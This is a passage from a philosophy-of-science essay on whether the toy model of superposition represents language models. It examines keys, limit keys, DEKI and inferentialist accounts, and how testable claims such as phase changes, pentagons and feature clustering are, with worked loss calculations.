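For uniform values between 0 and 1, s is 1/3, k is 1/6 and μ² is 1/4, so the threshold is 4/7. If every active feature has the value 1, then s, k and μ² are all 1, and the threshold is 1/3. For exponentially distributed values with a mean of 1, s is 2, k is 1/2 and μ² is 1, so the threshold is 1 and sharing is better at every density below 1.

A looser key could convert the exact threshold into a bound. Neither k nor μ² can exceed s, so the threshold is never below 1/3 for positive values. The claim would then be that two equally important features share a dimension whenever their density is below 1/3. This claim no longer depends on how the values are distributed, but it still assumes two independent features, one dimension, a squared error and a ReLU readout.

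An even looser key discards the numbers and keeps only the direction of the effect.

| What the key does with 4/7 | Resulting claim about a language model | What the claim takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it unchanged | Equally important features share a dimension below a density of 4/7 | The toy model's network, loss and data, including uniform values |
| Replaces it with a lower bound | Equally important features share a dimension below a density of 1/3 | The same, but with any distribution of positive values |
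| Keeps only the direction of the effect | Rarer features are more likely to share directions | A similar trade-off between storage and interference |

The claim in the last row is the only one that someone could plausibly make about language models today, but it is much less informative than the others. It predicts that a feature active on one token in a thousand is more likely to share its direction than a more common feature is, but not whether the rarer feature does share it.

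### Keys that rely on limits

Nguyen and Frigg describe a way to justify a key when one of the model's assumptions is false of its target. Their example is a film stunt in which a car jumps across the half-open Tower Bridge. In the model, the car is a perfect sphere that flies through a vacuum, but a real car meets air resistance. As air resistance approaches zero, the car's path approaches the path in the vacuum. If the real air resistance is small, the stunt planner can therefore infer that the car will roughly follow the path in the model. Nguyen and Frigg call this a limit key.

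A limit key fails if the limit is singular, meaning that what happens at exactly zero differs from what happens arbitrarily close to it. Nguyen and Frigg illustrate this with a function that has the value 2 at zero and the value 1 everywhere else, so anyone who inferred its other values from its value at zero would get them all wrong.

The toy model's independent features can be treated in the same way, as the extreme case of features with no correlation. Take two equally important features of density p that share one dimension, and let q be the probability that both are active at once. For independent features, q = p². With uniform values, the expected loss is q/3 if the features point in opposite directions and p/3 − p²/4 if one of them gets the dimension to itself. If they point in the same direction and the network outputs their average, the loss is p/3 − q/4. For a density of 0.01, the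 losses in thousandths are:

| How often one feature is active when the other is (q/p) | Opposite directions | Dimension for one feature | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.03 | 3.31 | 3.31 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 3.31 | 3.08 |
| 60% | 2.00 | 3.31 | 1.83 |
| 100% | 3.33 | 3.31 | 0.83 |

In the second row, the features occur together ten times as often as they would by chance. The loss from giving them opposite directions is ten times as high as in the first row, but this is still the best arrangement by a wide margin. A key that carries over the ranking of the arrangements is therefore safer than one that carries over the loss.

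Opposite directions and the same direction have equal losses when q/3 = p/3 − q/4, or q/p = 4/7. This is the same threshold as before, but it now applies to how often one feature occurs when the other does (q/p) instead of how often each occurs (p). The two quantities are equal in the basic toy model because the features are independent, but they can be very different in a language model. Two features that nearly always occur together should not point in opposite directions, however rare they are. A key for the toy model therefore has to specify which quantity the density stands for, and for correlated features the calculation supports using q/p.

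One result for dense features has a singular limit. If the two features are independent and their density is above 4/7, giving the dimension to one of them is exactly as good as pointing both in the same direction. Any positive correlation, however slight, makes pointing both in the same direction better. A limit key therefore cannot carry over the claim that a dedicated dimension is as good as any of these arrangements, which is true at zero correlation but false just above it. Such correlations are common in text, as Prieto and colleagues' word data show.

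Correlation is only one of the toy model's idealizations. Nguyen and Frigg admit that nobody could check every limit even for the bridge jump, where the car is not a sphere and the road is not perfectly flat. Scientists rely on background knowledge to judge that the remaining limits are well behaved. This has a long record of success in mechanics, but the toy model of superposition has no comparable theory to support it.

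Experiments can replace some of the missing theory. The blog post *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* responds to the common complaint that what works in a toy model may not work in a real one, or may work for different reasons. It recommends building a path of intermediate models between the two. If the toy and real models behave differently, the behavior must change somewhere along the path, and researchers can look for where. Prieto and colleagues took one step along such a path by keeping the toy network but training it on word occurrences.

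### A toy model that denotes nothing

A model can meet the second condition without meeting the first. Nguyen and Frigg's example is Maxwell's model of the ether, which is an ether-representation but not a representation of the ether. The toy model is similar when someone studies it only for its own sake. It is a superposition-representation and exemplifies superposition, but it has no target to impute properties to.

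The DEKI account treats the imagined larger network differently from Weisberg's classification, which would make that network the target of hypothetical modelling. Under DEKI, nothing can denote an object that doesn't exist, so if there is no such network, it cannot be the target. It can still be part of the interpretation, since a Z-representation may portray things that don't exist. The toy model portrays a large network squeezed into a small one, and its target, if it has one, is something else. This fits well with Verreault-Julien's proposal to treat the larger network as part of how the model depicts an actual target.

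DEKI also distinguishes a model without a target from an object that isn't a model. Conway's Game of Life would not count as a model in Nguyen and Frigg's sense, because its cells don't stand for anything and so it has no interpretation. A mathematician who worked out the best arrangement of vectors for the toy model's loss, without taking the vectors to be features of anything, would not have a model either. The equations and pentagons would be identical to those of Elhage and colleagues, but they would not portray a network that compresses its features.

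### Nguyen's defence of toy models

Nguyen (2019), in *It's Not a Game*, argues that toy models can accurately represent real targets, whereas *Talk about toy models* argues that they need not represent anything. For Nguyen, a toy model with an appropriate interpretation can be as accurate as a complicated one, though its users give up precision in return for generality. Nguyen rejects the common assumption that an accurate model has to be suitably similar to its target, under which a model as unrealistic as Schelling's could hardly be accurate. *It's Not a Game* extends this to idealization as a whole, arguing that a model can distort features of its target without misrepresenting them.

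Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain*, describes how Nguyen applies the idea to Schelling's model. Nguyen claims that if Chicago's residents have weak preferences about their neighbours' skin colour, the city is susceptible to segregation. He doesn't claim that these preferences would almost always segregate the city, as they do the agents in the model. Chicago can be susceptible even if something else prevents the segregation, just as glass is fragile even while it is safely wrapped.

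For the toy model of superposition, the same conversion turns the exact results for particular ReLU networks into the claim that a network with sparse features and a nonlinear readout is susceptible to superposition. A language model without superposition would not refute this claim if, for example, its developers had suppressed superposition by adding a penalty to the loss.

In *Mirrors Without Warnings*, Frigg and Nguyen answer the worry that such conversions are a way of excusing false models. They discuss three claims that cannot all be true: that scientists should accept only what is true, that the claims of science must be taken literally, and that much acceptable science is false if taken literally. Population geneticists, for instance, rely on the Hardy–Weinberg model, which assumes an infinite population. Elgin gives up the first claim and treats such models as useful falsehoods,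 while Frigg and Nguyen give up the claim that science must be taken literally. On their view, someone could accept that the toy model's features are independent without taking this to mean that a language model's features are too.

Verreault-Julien accepts that Nguyen's claim about susceptibility can be true but denies that it explains why a city is segregated. An explanation of the form "p because q" requires that p and q are both true and that q is the reason for p. Chicago could be segregated, and susceptible to segregation from weak preferences, even if something else caused its segregation. Schelling's model would then give only a possible explanation.

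This objection is serious for the toy model of superposition, because Elhage and colleagues wanted to explain polysemantic neurons. A language model might be susceptible to superposition even though its polysemantic neurons result only from a rotation of its feature directions. To rule this out, researchers would need evidence that superposition had actually occurred in that language model.

Verreault-Julien also reports that Nguyen disagrees with Reutlinger and colleagues about how such tendencies combine. Physicists know how gravity and air resistance together determine the fall of a leaf, so they can use a law about falling in a vacuum to explain its motion. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that nobody has comparable laws for the causes of segregation. Nguyen can reply that the claim about susceptibility doesn't need such laws. But predicting how much superposition a particular language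 model has would require them, because training data, architecture and penalties may all affect the amount.

The kind of generality a toy model gains also matters, and Elliott-Graves counts Nguyen among the philosophers who don't separate general from generic use. The claim about susceptibility needs support from a range of networks if it is about every network with sparse features, but the toy networks already provide much of the support if it is about how sparsity affects the trade-off between storage and interference.

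### Whether some key makes any model accurate

One objection is that if any key is allowed, any object could accurately represent any other, even a salt shaker Madagascar. Suppose researchers found a way to count the features of a language model and got three per dimension, where a toy network of similar sparsity has two. Someone could then choose a key that multiplies the toy network's figure by 1.5 and call the toy model accurate. If the count had been eight per dimension, they could have chosen a key that multiplies by four.

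The four conditions don't exclude these keys. Nguyen and Frigg allow any operation that turns one set of properties into another, and they leave scientists to specify the key. But they insist that nobody can use a model to reason about its target without knowing the key. The key that multiplies by 1.5 fails this test because the researchers had to know the answer before they could choose it. It makes the representation accurate in one respect but doesn't tell anyone anything new.

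This suggests that a model's users must choose the key before they check the result. Froude's key meets this requirement. It was based on observations of ships and models, but the same calculation applies to a new hull, and measurements of the finished ship could show the prediction to be wrong. The result used to check the key must not be one of the results used to choose it. Researchers could legitimately choose the factor of 1.5 by comparing the toy model with one language model, provided they then tested it on others.

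Fixing the key in advance isn't enough. A key can be so loose that no result would contradict it, such as one that converts the whole toy model into "some features of language models may overlap". A key can also produce a correct figure by luck. Its users therefore need a reason to expect the conversion to work, which may come from theory, as with limits, or from earlier successes. The reason doesn't have to be a resemblance. Nguyen and Frigg give the example of litmus paper, which indicates acidity reliably although its redness is nothing like acidity.

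With these additions, the objection is much weaker against well-tested models, but it remains a problem for toy models. Nguyen's looser keys make accuracy easier to achieve, and the truth of an easily satisfied claim is weak evidence that the model captures anything important. The claim that rarer features are more likely to share directions is better than "some features may overlap", because it would be false if rare features usually had their own directions and common ones did not. It would be stronger still if someone stated in advance how large the difference should be.

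### How much of a key superposition has

*Toy Models of Superposition* contains part of a key, because Elhage and colleagues name the results they expect to carry over to real networks. But they provide no rule for converting numbers such as a threshold or a count of features per dimension.

Their justification is also incomplete. Researchers had already made some of the observations that support the toy models' predictions, so the agreement is partly a fit to known facts. Prieto and colleagues later found that correlated words formed clusters and circles in the same kind of network, which is a better reason to change one part of the key. The key should convert "the directions form regular shapes" into something like "the arrangement of the directions depends on which features occur together".

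A complete key would be easiest to write one claim at a time. For the claim about rare features, it would have to specify how to find a language model's features and how strongly a feature must respond to count as active. It would also need a measure of how much features share dimensions. The toy model already has one, the fraction of a dimension that each feature receives, which researchers could calculate for any set of directions.

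The key also has to account for importance. Rare features may contribute less to a language model's predictions, and in the toy model an unimportant feature may get no direction. A comparison of rare and common features should therefore hold importance roughly constant. The resulting claim might be that the rarest tenth of features in the residual stream after the tenth layer of a named language model get, on average, less than half the fraction of a dimension that equally important features in the most common tenth get. The factor of one half is only an illustration, and anyone proposing it would have to derive it from a toy network with a realistic range of densities.

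Before measuring anything, they would also have to choose how many directions to search for, because that number affects how much the directions overlap.

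## Inferentialist accounts: representing without a special relation to the target

On the DEKI account, people can learn about a language model from the toy model only if the toy model denotes the language model. Inferentialists instead start from the conclusions that people draw about a target by studying a model, and explain representation in terms of those conclusions.

### Suárez's two conditions

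Suárez's *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation* (2004) sets two conditions for a model to represent a target. The model's representational force must point to the target, and the model must allow competent and informed people to draw specific inferences about the target. This force is the model's capacity to lead such people to consider the target, and it comes from how people use the model. For example, a spiral staircase can represent a spring or the structure of DNA.

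An inference is specific if an arbitrary sign would not have supported it equally well. Suárez imagines two pens lying on a sheet of paper. Someone can infer that two ships might collide if the pens stand for the ships and the paper for the sea, but not if the pens stand for the sea and the paper for the ships. Anyone can stipulate either arrangement, so stipulation alone does not produce a scientific representation.

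The inferences have to be correct as reasoning, but their conclusions can be false, so a model can misrepresent its target. For example, someone who sees a photograph of Suárez waving a Union Jack at a royal parade might reasonably but wrongly infer that he is British. Suárez also allows targets that do not exist. On his account, unlike DEKI, the imagined larger network could therefore be a target even if no such network exists, although nobody could check a conclusion about it.

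The toy model easily meets both conditions. Elhage and colleagues use it to direct attention to language models, and readers can infer from it that rare features are more likely than common ones to share directions. Elhage and colleagues also use it to direct attention to other targets. Suárez calls a model's force ambiguous when people are unsure which use of the model applies, and this fairly describes the toy model.

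Suárez does not claim that the two conditions are sufficient and doubts that there is anything deeper to find. In *Mauricio Suárez, Inference and Representation*, a review of Suárez's 2024 book, Nguyen (2025) objects that the conditions do not explain why people may draw one inference from a model rather than another. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure that the pentagons would. Both inferences are specific and concern the same networks, so Suárez's conditions give no reason to treat them differently.

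The book distinguishes two sorts of rules, as Hudson (2024) explains in *Inference and Representation*. Vertical rules govern reasoning within a model, and horizontal rules govern reasoning from the model to its target. The toy model's vertical rules are clear, since we can calculate the loss of a given arrangement of features, but Elhage and colleagues left the horizontal rules unclear.

### Five entitlements

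Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022), in *An Inferentialist-Expressivist Manifesto*, try to specify what justifies inferences from a model to its target. On their view, a model represents a target if and only if it supports scientifically justified inferences that answer questions about the target. They do not require similarity or denotation.

They treat the word "represents" much as the philosopher Robert Brandom treats "true". If Hannah says that cheese is life and Andrea replies that this is true, Andrea endorses Hannah's claim without adding to its content. Likewise, someone who says that the toy model represents a language model endorses a set of inferences from one to the other, rather than reporting a further relation between them. To say that part of a model denotes something is also to endorse inferences about that thing.

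An inference is justified once the scientific community has secured five entitlements. The table applies them to the inference that, because rare features in the toy model are more likely to share dimensions than equally important common ones, the same is true in the residual stream of a particular language model.

| Entitlement | What it requires | Do researchers have it here? |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The conclusion answers a question that guides the inquiry, and the idealizations do not distort the answer | Yes, unless correlations between features change the answer |
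| Characterization | Scientists have interpreted the parts of the model appropriately for studying the target | Only in part |
| Measurement | Measurements of the target reliably supply values for the model | No |
| Derivation | The result follows from the model | Yes |
| No defeaters | Nothing refutes the conclusion or undercuts the model's support for it | Not yet |

Derivation takes a little more work, because the inference compares rare and common features within one network, while most of the experiments by Elhage and colleagues gave all features in a network the same density and so compare one network with another. Suppose a network has two dimensions for three independent, equally important features with densities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The expected loss from two features sharing a dimension in opposite directions is again one third of the probability that both are active. If the two rare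 features share, the loss is 0.1 × 0.1/3, or 0.0033. If the common feature shares with a rare one, it is 0.5 × 0.1/3, or 0.0167. The rare features should therefore share, and the common one should get its own dimension.

Khalifa and colleagues illustrate characterization with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe how predator and prey populations rise and fall. One term stands for the growth of the prey, but it implies that without predators the prey would multiply forever, and ecologists debated whether this interpretation was acceptable. In the toy model, h can reasonably be interpreted as the residual stream and the columns of W as directions in it. The entries of x are harder to interpret because there is disagreement over what counts as a feature.

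That disagreement also hinders measurement. Biologists who applied the Lotka–Volterra equations to Canadian lynx could use the Hudson's Bay Company's fur-trading records, although some of the results fitted very badly. Khalifa and colleagues accept that some conclusions need no measured values, such as the conclusion that predator and prey populations can be stable under certain conditions. But the inference about rare features needs at least a ranking of features by frequency. Researchers can count how often a direction in the residual stream is active, but that count gives a feature's frequency only if the direction corresponds to a feature.

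Correlation between features could defeat the inference. Suppose the two rare features in the example are no longer independent, and each is active on 60 per cent of the inputs on which the other is. If they share a dimension in opposite directions, the loss is 0.06/3, or 0.020. If they share it in the same direction and the network outputs their average, the loss is 0.1/3 − 0.06/4, or 0.018. Both losses are higher than 0.0167, the loss when the common feature shares a dimension with one of the rare ones. The common feature should therefore share a dimension, and one of the rare features should get its own. Researchers could restrict the inference to rare features that seldom occur together, but they would have to measure how often features occur together.

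The inference is therefore not yet justified, so on this account it gives no reason to call the toy model a representation of the language model. Another inference might give one. Researchers can already justify the claim that some neural networks can store more features than they have dimensions, but the toy network is evidence for that claim as an example, like the albino crow, and not as a stand-in for another network.

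### Sartori's objection that reference comes back in

Sartori, in *Smugglers of reference*, defends DEKI and argues that Khalifa and colleagues rely on denotation without admitting it. Interpreting a variable in the Lotka–Volterra model as "prey" does not yet describe any real prey, because the model's prey is a continuous quantity that shrinks only when predators eat it. Scientists can't call this an idealization until they compare it with an actual population. They also can't decide whether a result is relevant to a target without first identifying the target.

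Khalifa and colleagues anticipated this objection. They admit that scientists use words that refer to things, such as "the rabbit population", when they ask questions and interpret a model. But they hold that reference is a relation between language and the world, and doesn't require a further one between the model and the world.

This reply rebuts the charge that inferentialist accounts need a special kind of denotation for models, but it still requires something to pick out the target. The difference from DEKI is also smaller than it looks, because Frigg and Nguyen suggest that models often get their denotation from language. If a researcher asks about the residual stream of a named language model, those words identify the target on either account.

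Sartori's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that people can use a model to represent something without endorsing any conclusions about it. In the steady-state model of cosmology, the universe expands but had no Big Bang. Cosmologists worked on this model for almost twenty years before observations of background radiation led most of them to reject it. They used it to form hypotheses about the universe without first having to justify its predictions.

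Likewise, the toy model's claim that rare features share directions more often is already a hypothesis about language models, although researchers have not secured all five entitlements. If a model represents its target only once conclusions about the target are justified, inferentialists need another way to describe what the toy model contributes before then. Suárez's version avoids this difficulty because it requires correct reasoning but not justified conclusions.

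Sartori also objects that the account gives every model far too many targets. A hammer supports justified conclusions about the hands that hold it and the nails it hits, but it does not represent them. Similarly, the final weights of a toy network could support conclusions about the training method that produced them without representing it. Khalifa and colleagues could reply that relevance excludes these conclusions because they do not answer the questions that guide the inquiry. This reply is reasonable only if the questions specify what they are about.

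### Sullivan and Kieval on deep networks

Philosophers have debated a related question about large neural networks that scientists use to study other things. Sullivan argued in 2023 that such networks represent their targets the way toy models do. One example is a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. It processes images resized to 299 by 299 pixels, and its calculations have little in common with the biology of skin. On a similarity account, it might not represent melanoma.

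Sullivan instead applies Nguyen's view that a toy model needs only a suitable conversion. For the melanoma network, the conversion has two steps. An interpretability method first identifies what the network relied on in the image. A further interpretation then turns this into a claim about moles, for example that certain differences in pigmentation may indicate melanoma.

Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, replies that scientists who use generic networks usually do no such interpreting. They give the network data and read off a prediction, without assigning its parts to parts of the target. Kieval accepts that these scientists can secure relevance, measurement and derivation, but not characterization. Kieval thinks interpretability methods don't fill this gap because they mainly explain the network, not the disease. Kieval says the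 networks lack interpretable parts partly because neurons tend to be polysemantic, and cites *Toy Models of Superposition* for this.

The response that any inference from one thing to another is enough for representation risks making the term trivial, though Kieval thinks Suárez's account might permit this. Kieval prefers to credit design choices that build in knowledge of the target, and calls this indirect characterization. AlphaFold2's designers, for example, made its estimates of protein structure respect the geometric fact that the distance between two amino acids cannot exceed the length of a detour through a third.

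The complaint about uninterpreted parts mostly does not apply to the toy superposition network. Before training began, Elhage and colleagues decided what each input stood for. The version with 20 features and 5 dimensions has 100 weights and 20 biases, and each belongs to a known feature. Researchers can therefore interpret the network part by part, even though its hidden axes are arbitrary. Kieval's argument is also mainly about networks that scientists use to predict things other than networks.

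But characterization requires an interpretation that suits the target, and the designers' interpretation covers only the synthetic data. They know exactly which direction belongs to entry 7 of the input vector, but not what entry 7 corresponds to in a language model. The melanoma network has nearly the opposite problem, because its inputs are photographs of actual moles but the meaning of its internal parts is obscure.

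Indirect characterization helps the toy model somewhat. Its sparse features and varied importances reflect beliefs about real data, but its uniform distribution does not. The assumption that features are independent is another weak point, because the example with correlated rare features shows that it can lead to the wrong arrangement. Sullivan suggests that even people who deny that networks represent anything should check for such failures of idealization.

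### The target in the question

Under inferentialism, researchers still need to name a target, and they do so in the question they ask. "Why would a network give two features overlapping directions?" is about superposition as a phenomenon, and experiments on the toy model give a well-supported answer, at least for sparse features and a ReLU readout. The same experiments supply part of the answer to a question about a particular system, such as "Do rare features share directions more often in the residual stream of this language model?", but researchers would also need to define and measure that system's features.

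This change is useful because it allows the toy model to represent one target well and another badly or not at all. *Toy Models of Superposition* as a whole doesn't need a single target. But each question has to be specific enough to show which entitlements it requires. If a question is about what happens in "real networks", researchers can't tell which network to measure, or whether one exception would make the answer false.

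## Why an unstated target makes claims about language models hard to test

A key result in *Toy Models of Superposition* is that a phase change governs whether a network stores a feature in superposition. Anyone who wanted to check this in a language model would have to decide which layer to examine, what to count as a feature there, and how sudden a change must be to count as a phase change. Elhage and colleagues left these decisions to the reader, which makes the claim hard to test, along with most other claims that people might carry over from the toy model.

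### The argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. A claim about language models is testable only if people can agree in advance on an observation that would count against it.
2. If the claim comes from a model, this takes a target, a matching between the parts of the model and the parts of the target, and a tolerance for error.
3. For most results of the toy model, Elhage and colleagues left at least one of these open.
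4. So no observation clearly counts against those results as claims about language models, and someone whose claim fails a test can say that it was about a different target.

Suppose the builder of the model ship predicts the resistance of the SS Monterey, claiming accuracy to within 5 per cent, and the actual figure is 20 per cent higher. The prediction is then wrong. If nobody had said which liner the prediction was for, it might still be right about another one. If nobody had said how to convert the model's resistance into the ship's, there would be no predicted figure to compare with the actual one. If nobody had stated a margin of error, the builder could call the result close enough.

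Some claims don't need all of this. For example, "Some neural networks store more features than they have dimensions" needs no tolerance. The argument also doesn't show that any claim about language models is false.

Every scientific test rests on further assumptions, so people can always blame one of those instead of the claim being tested. The shipbuilder could blame the formula for friction, but that formula came from experiments on planks, which anyone can repeat. Users of the toy model often can't check the assumption they would blame, because it concerns the features of a language model, and nobody has a list of those.

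A disagreement about small amounts of interference shows how hard such claims can be to test. In the toy model, positive interference always worsens the output, because a negative bias that removes it also lowers the readout of the feature itself. The blog post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* argues that real networks presumably learn to ignore small interference entirely, and that the toy model may be importantly wrong about this. As evidence, it cites Google DeepMind's work with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, often called a dictionary. On the language model Gemma-7B, autoencoders that round small values to zero did better than those with an ordinary ReLU.

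A defender of the toy model could reply that it was about superposition in general, not about Gemma. They could also say that the autoencoder's activation function is part of the researchers' instrument, so it does not correspond to the toy model's ReLU. Or they could say that the toy model was only meant to be roughly right. All three replies are reasonable, and nothing in *Toy Models of Superposition* rules them out.

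### The phase-change claim, target by target

In the toy model, the claim has a clear meaning. With one dimension for two equally important features, the model can share the dimension between them or dedicate it to one. The two options have equal losses at a density of 4/7, so the lowest loss does not jump there. As density rises past this point, the slope of the lowest loss drops from 0.38 to 0.05, and the weights switch from [1, −1] to [1, 0]. Physicists call a change first-order when the slope jumps like this, and Elhage and colleagues apply the same criterion.

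What would confirm or refute the claim elsewhere depends on the target:

| Target | What would confirm the claim | What would refute it | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The toy network | The weights jump as density changes | The weights shift smoothly | Yes; they jump across most of the border and shift smoothly across part of it |
| One trained network, such as InceptionV1 | As a feature gets rarer in the training data, it abruptly loses its own dimension | It loses its dimension gradually | Only after someone has identified the feature |
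| Transformer language models | Abrupt changes in all of them, or in most | Gradual change in one, or in most | Not yet, and the claim does not specify "all" or "most" |
| Neural networks in general | For "some", one example | For "all", one exception | Yes; "some" is true and "all" is false |
| Superposition as a phenomenon | Sharp borders wherever features are sparse and the readout is nonlinear | Gradual change under those conditions | Yes, in small networks, with mixed results |
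| The imagined larger network | Nothing, because it has no superposition | Nothing | No |

Even for the toy network, the answer depends on what counts as a phase change. Elhage and colleagues compare superposition to ice, which has several crystal forms, because features can move from pairs to pentagons without leaving superposition. There are therefore several borders between phases, and the claim does not specify which one it concerns. Physicists also recognise continuous phase transitions, which involve no jump. Guo and colleagues found such a transition when they widened a toy network with 10,000 features. In statistical physics, random fluctuations are expected to grow near a continuous transition. Guo and colleagues saw fluctuations in the share of stored features increase only mildly and found no peak in fluctuations of the loss, and they did not locate the critical width precisely.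 A gradual change in a language model would refute the claim in Elhage and colleagues' sense of "phase change", but it might confirm it in the physicists' sense.

To run the experiment for a single network, someone could train a small language model many times on nearly the same text, varying how often the text mentions one invented person, from one token in a hundred to one in a million. If the model has a direction for that person, the direction's fraction of a dimension should drop suddenly at some frequency. The experimenters would have to find the direction without assuming the answer. They also could not predict the frequency at which the drop occurs, because it depends on the feature's importance as well.

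The entry for neural networks in general is based on *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025). In a mixture of experts, a router sends each input to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Chaudhari and colleagues gave each expert its own version of the toy model's weights and mapped its behaviour for two or three features and one or two dimensions. With a single expert, they found the sharp borders reported in 2022. With more experts, the sudden changes disappeared, although some experts still resembled the single-expert case. In several set-ups, sparsities from about 0.48 to 0.7 gave a mixture of dedicated, shared and ignored features. These are trained neural networks, so the phase-change claim is false of neural networks in general, though it is true of some, including the toy model.

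Chaudhari and colleagues point out that Qwen3, Mixtral and Gemini are mixtures of experts. The results from small mixtures of experts don't establish that these language models have no phase changes, because the small mixtures are toy networks too. Part of the effect may also come from the extra dimensions. With two features and two one-dimensional experts, each feature can have its own dimension, so there is less benefit in sharing. A defender of the claim could add that it was only ever about dense networks, in which every input passes through all the neurons. That may well be right, but Elhage and colleagues did not state the restriction.

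They did make a related prediction that was definite enough to test. They expected mixtures of experts to have less superposition than dense networks, because dividing neurons among experts already takes advantage of sparsity. Chaudhari and colleagues compared networks with the same total number of parameters. The dense network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, stored the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell as the number of experts rose. The prediction specified an architecture, a quantity and a direction, so a rise in the ratio would have counted against it. The prediction held in these toy networks, but the test doesn't show whether it holds for trained language models.

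The claim is best supported when read as a claim about superposition as a phenomenon. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) uses a toy model with a different activation function, which computes with its features instead of compressing them. Its phase diagram differs in detail from the one Elhage and colleagues found but agrees with it in three qualitative respects. This comparison and the results on experts together suggest a claim about dense networks with sparse features. Researchers can keep testing that claim in small networks.

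### Looking for a pentagon

Interpretability researchers have also asked a much more precise question, which is whether anyone can find a pentagon of features in the residual stream of a real language model. The parts are easy to match because each corner of the pentagon is the direction of one feature. In a regular pentagon, the cosine of the angle between neighbouring directions is 0.31, and between non-neighbouring directions it is −0.81. A researcher could state beforehand that five directions count as a pentagon if every cosine is within 0.05 of the corresponding value.

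Finding a pentagon in a language model would be hard to dismiss as chance. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is usually within a few hundredths of zero and almost never reaches −0.81. Failing to find a pentagon would be less conclusive, because the researcher's method might have missed some features. Repeated failures, in several models and with several methods, would make it unlikely that language models contain pentagons, but they would not count against the phase-change claim.

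*Spectral Superposition* (2026) notes that trained toy models come close to using up their capacity, meaning that the fractions of a dimension that the features receive add up to nearly the number of dimensions available. The paper proves that if the fractions add up to exactly that number, the features separate into groups, each spread evenly over its own part of the space. A layer of a language model that met this condition would be a good place to search for regular shapes, but checking the condition requires the fractions for all of the layer's features.

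### Circles, clusters and opposite pairs

So far, researchers have found arrangements of features in language models that look different from the toy model's small regular shapes. Prieto and colleagues point to earlier studies that found the months of the year arranged in a circle, and clusters of related features. Some categories do form polytopes, the counterparts of polygons and solids in any number of dimensions, but Prieto and colleagues note that these are not the regular polytopes of the toy model.

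Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, studied dictionaries that sparse autoencoders had produced from language models. They found that features that occur together lie much closer together than they would if the geometry were random. Mathematics and code features, for example, form a "lobe" of their own. The toy model is compatible with this result, but also with correlated features lying far apart. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten correlated features, the directions within each set were almost perpendicular to one another. When the toy model has too few dimensions for that, it puts correlated features side by side. The clustering in language models therefore doesn't test the toy model unless someone first measures how many dimensions are available to the features.

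Prieto and colleagues' own account of clusters and circles is easier to test. In their networks, the ordered arrangement of the months disappears as the hidden layer gets wider, and the arrangement of the first ten Roman numerals disappears at a greater width. Researchers could look for the same pattern in language models of different widths, trained on the same data with the same penalty on large weights. Finding equally strong arrangements in the widest models would count against extending the account to language models.

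A circle alone is not evidence of superposition. Networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, also develop circles, although their training data contain no correlations between the numbers. These networks calculate with the sine and cosine of an angle, which form a circle when plotted against each other. Prieto and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether an arrangement reflects how often the features occur together.

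Opposite pairs are the only shape from the toy model that researchers have reported in dictionaries of this kind, in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). However, dictionary entries that are active more often are more likely to have an opposite, whereas the toy model forms opposite pairs when features are sparse. The paper suggests that the two entries of a pair represent the two ends of a single line. A pair would then be one quantity in one dimension, with no superposition. Whether the pairs support the toy model depends on whether a feature corresponds to one entry or to the whole line, which researchers would have to decide before looking for pairs.

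### The four checks in the 2022 paper

The best validation Elhage and colleagues offered for the toy models was that the models' predictions agree with four observations of polysemantic neurons. Researchers had already made all four observations, so these "predictions" were not forecasts.

The simplest observation is that polysemantic neurons exist. According to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, neuroscientists were discussing such neurons in the brain in the 1960s, and researchers had been reporting them in vision networks for years. These neurons led people to propose superposition, so their existence is little support for it. The experiment was still informative, because toy networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer might not have developed them.

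Clean and polysemantic neurons often share a layer, as researchers had seen in InceptionV1. The absolute-value network reproduces this at some densities, but at others its neurons are all clean or all polysemantic. Nobody had measured the densities in InceptionV1, so a layer of any composition would have fitted the network's results.

The remaining two observations are that polysemantic neurons are especially common in InceptionV1's later layers and in the first MLP layer of language models. Elhage and colleagues explain both by the rarity of the features there, such as floppy ears, which are rarer in photographs than edges. Both explanations are plausible, but they rest on guesses about which features the layers contain, and nobody measured how rare those features are. If InceptionV1 had shown the reverse pattern, someone could have explained it by saying that its later features are more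 important, since more important features in the toy model are also less likely to share dimensions.

The explanation for InceptionV1 could be tested properly. People can count how often edges and floppy ears occur in a sample of photographs without looking inside the network. If they did this for a few dozen properties that clean neurons detect in different layers, and the properties from later layers were no rarer than those from earlier layers, that would be evidence against the explanation.

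The observations also have rival explanations. According to the blog post, one of the most likely is that training stops at a good but suboptimal solution, in which neurons mix unrelated features by accident. Rare features make this more likely, because there is little pressure during training to separate two features that rarely occur together. This explanation therefore also predicts more polysemantic neurons where features are rarer, so the observations about depth do not favour superposition over it.

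A network may also have to mix features in order to compute something. It can multiply x and y by using the identity

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4

with some neurons responding to the sum and others to the difference. A researcher who varies x and y separately will find that these neurons respond to both, although there are only two quantities and at least as many neurons. The post includes a network with four neurons that learned roughly this method.

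The post's author still thinks that superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of polysemanticity, and admits having no demonstration of the alternatives in a real model. That judgment seems fair. Researchers would have to count a network's features to distinguish superposition from the alternatives, because only superposition requires more features than dimensions.

### Features that researchers have to infer

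Features are easy to count in the toy model because the experimenter chose them. For language models, the most popular method of finding features is sparse dictionary learning, which includes sparse autoencoders. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method assumes that features are directions and that only a few are active at a time. The toy model makes the same assumptions. The researcher also chooses the number of entries in the dictionary, so a dictionary with more entries than the layer has dimensions is not evidence of superposition.

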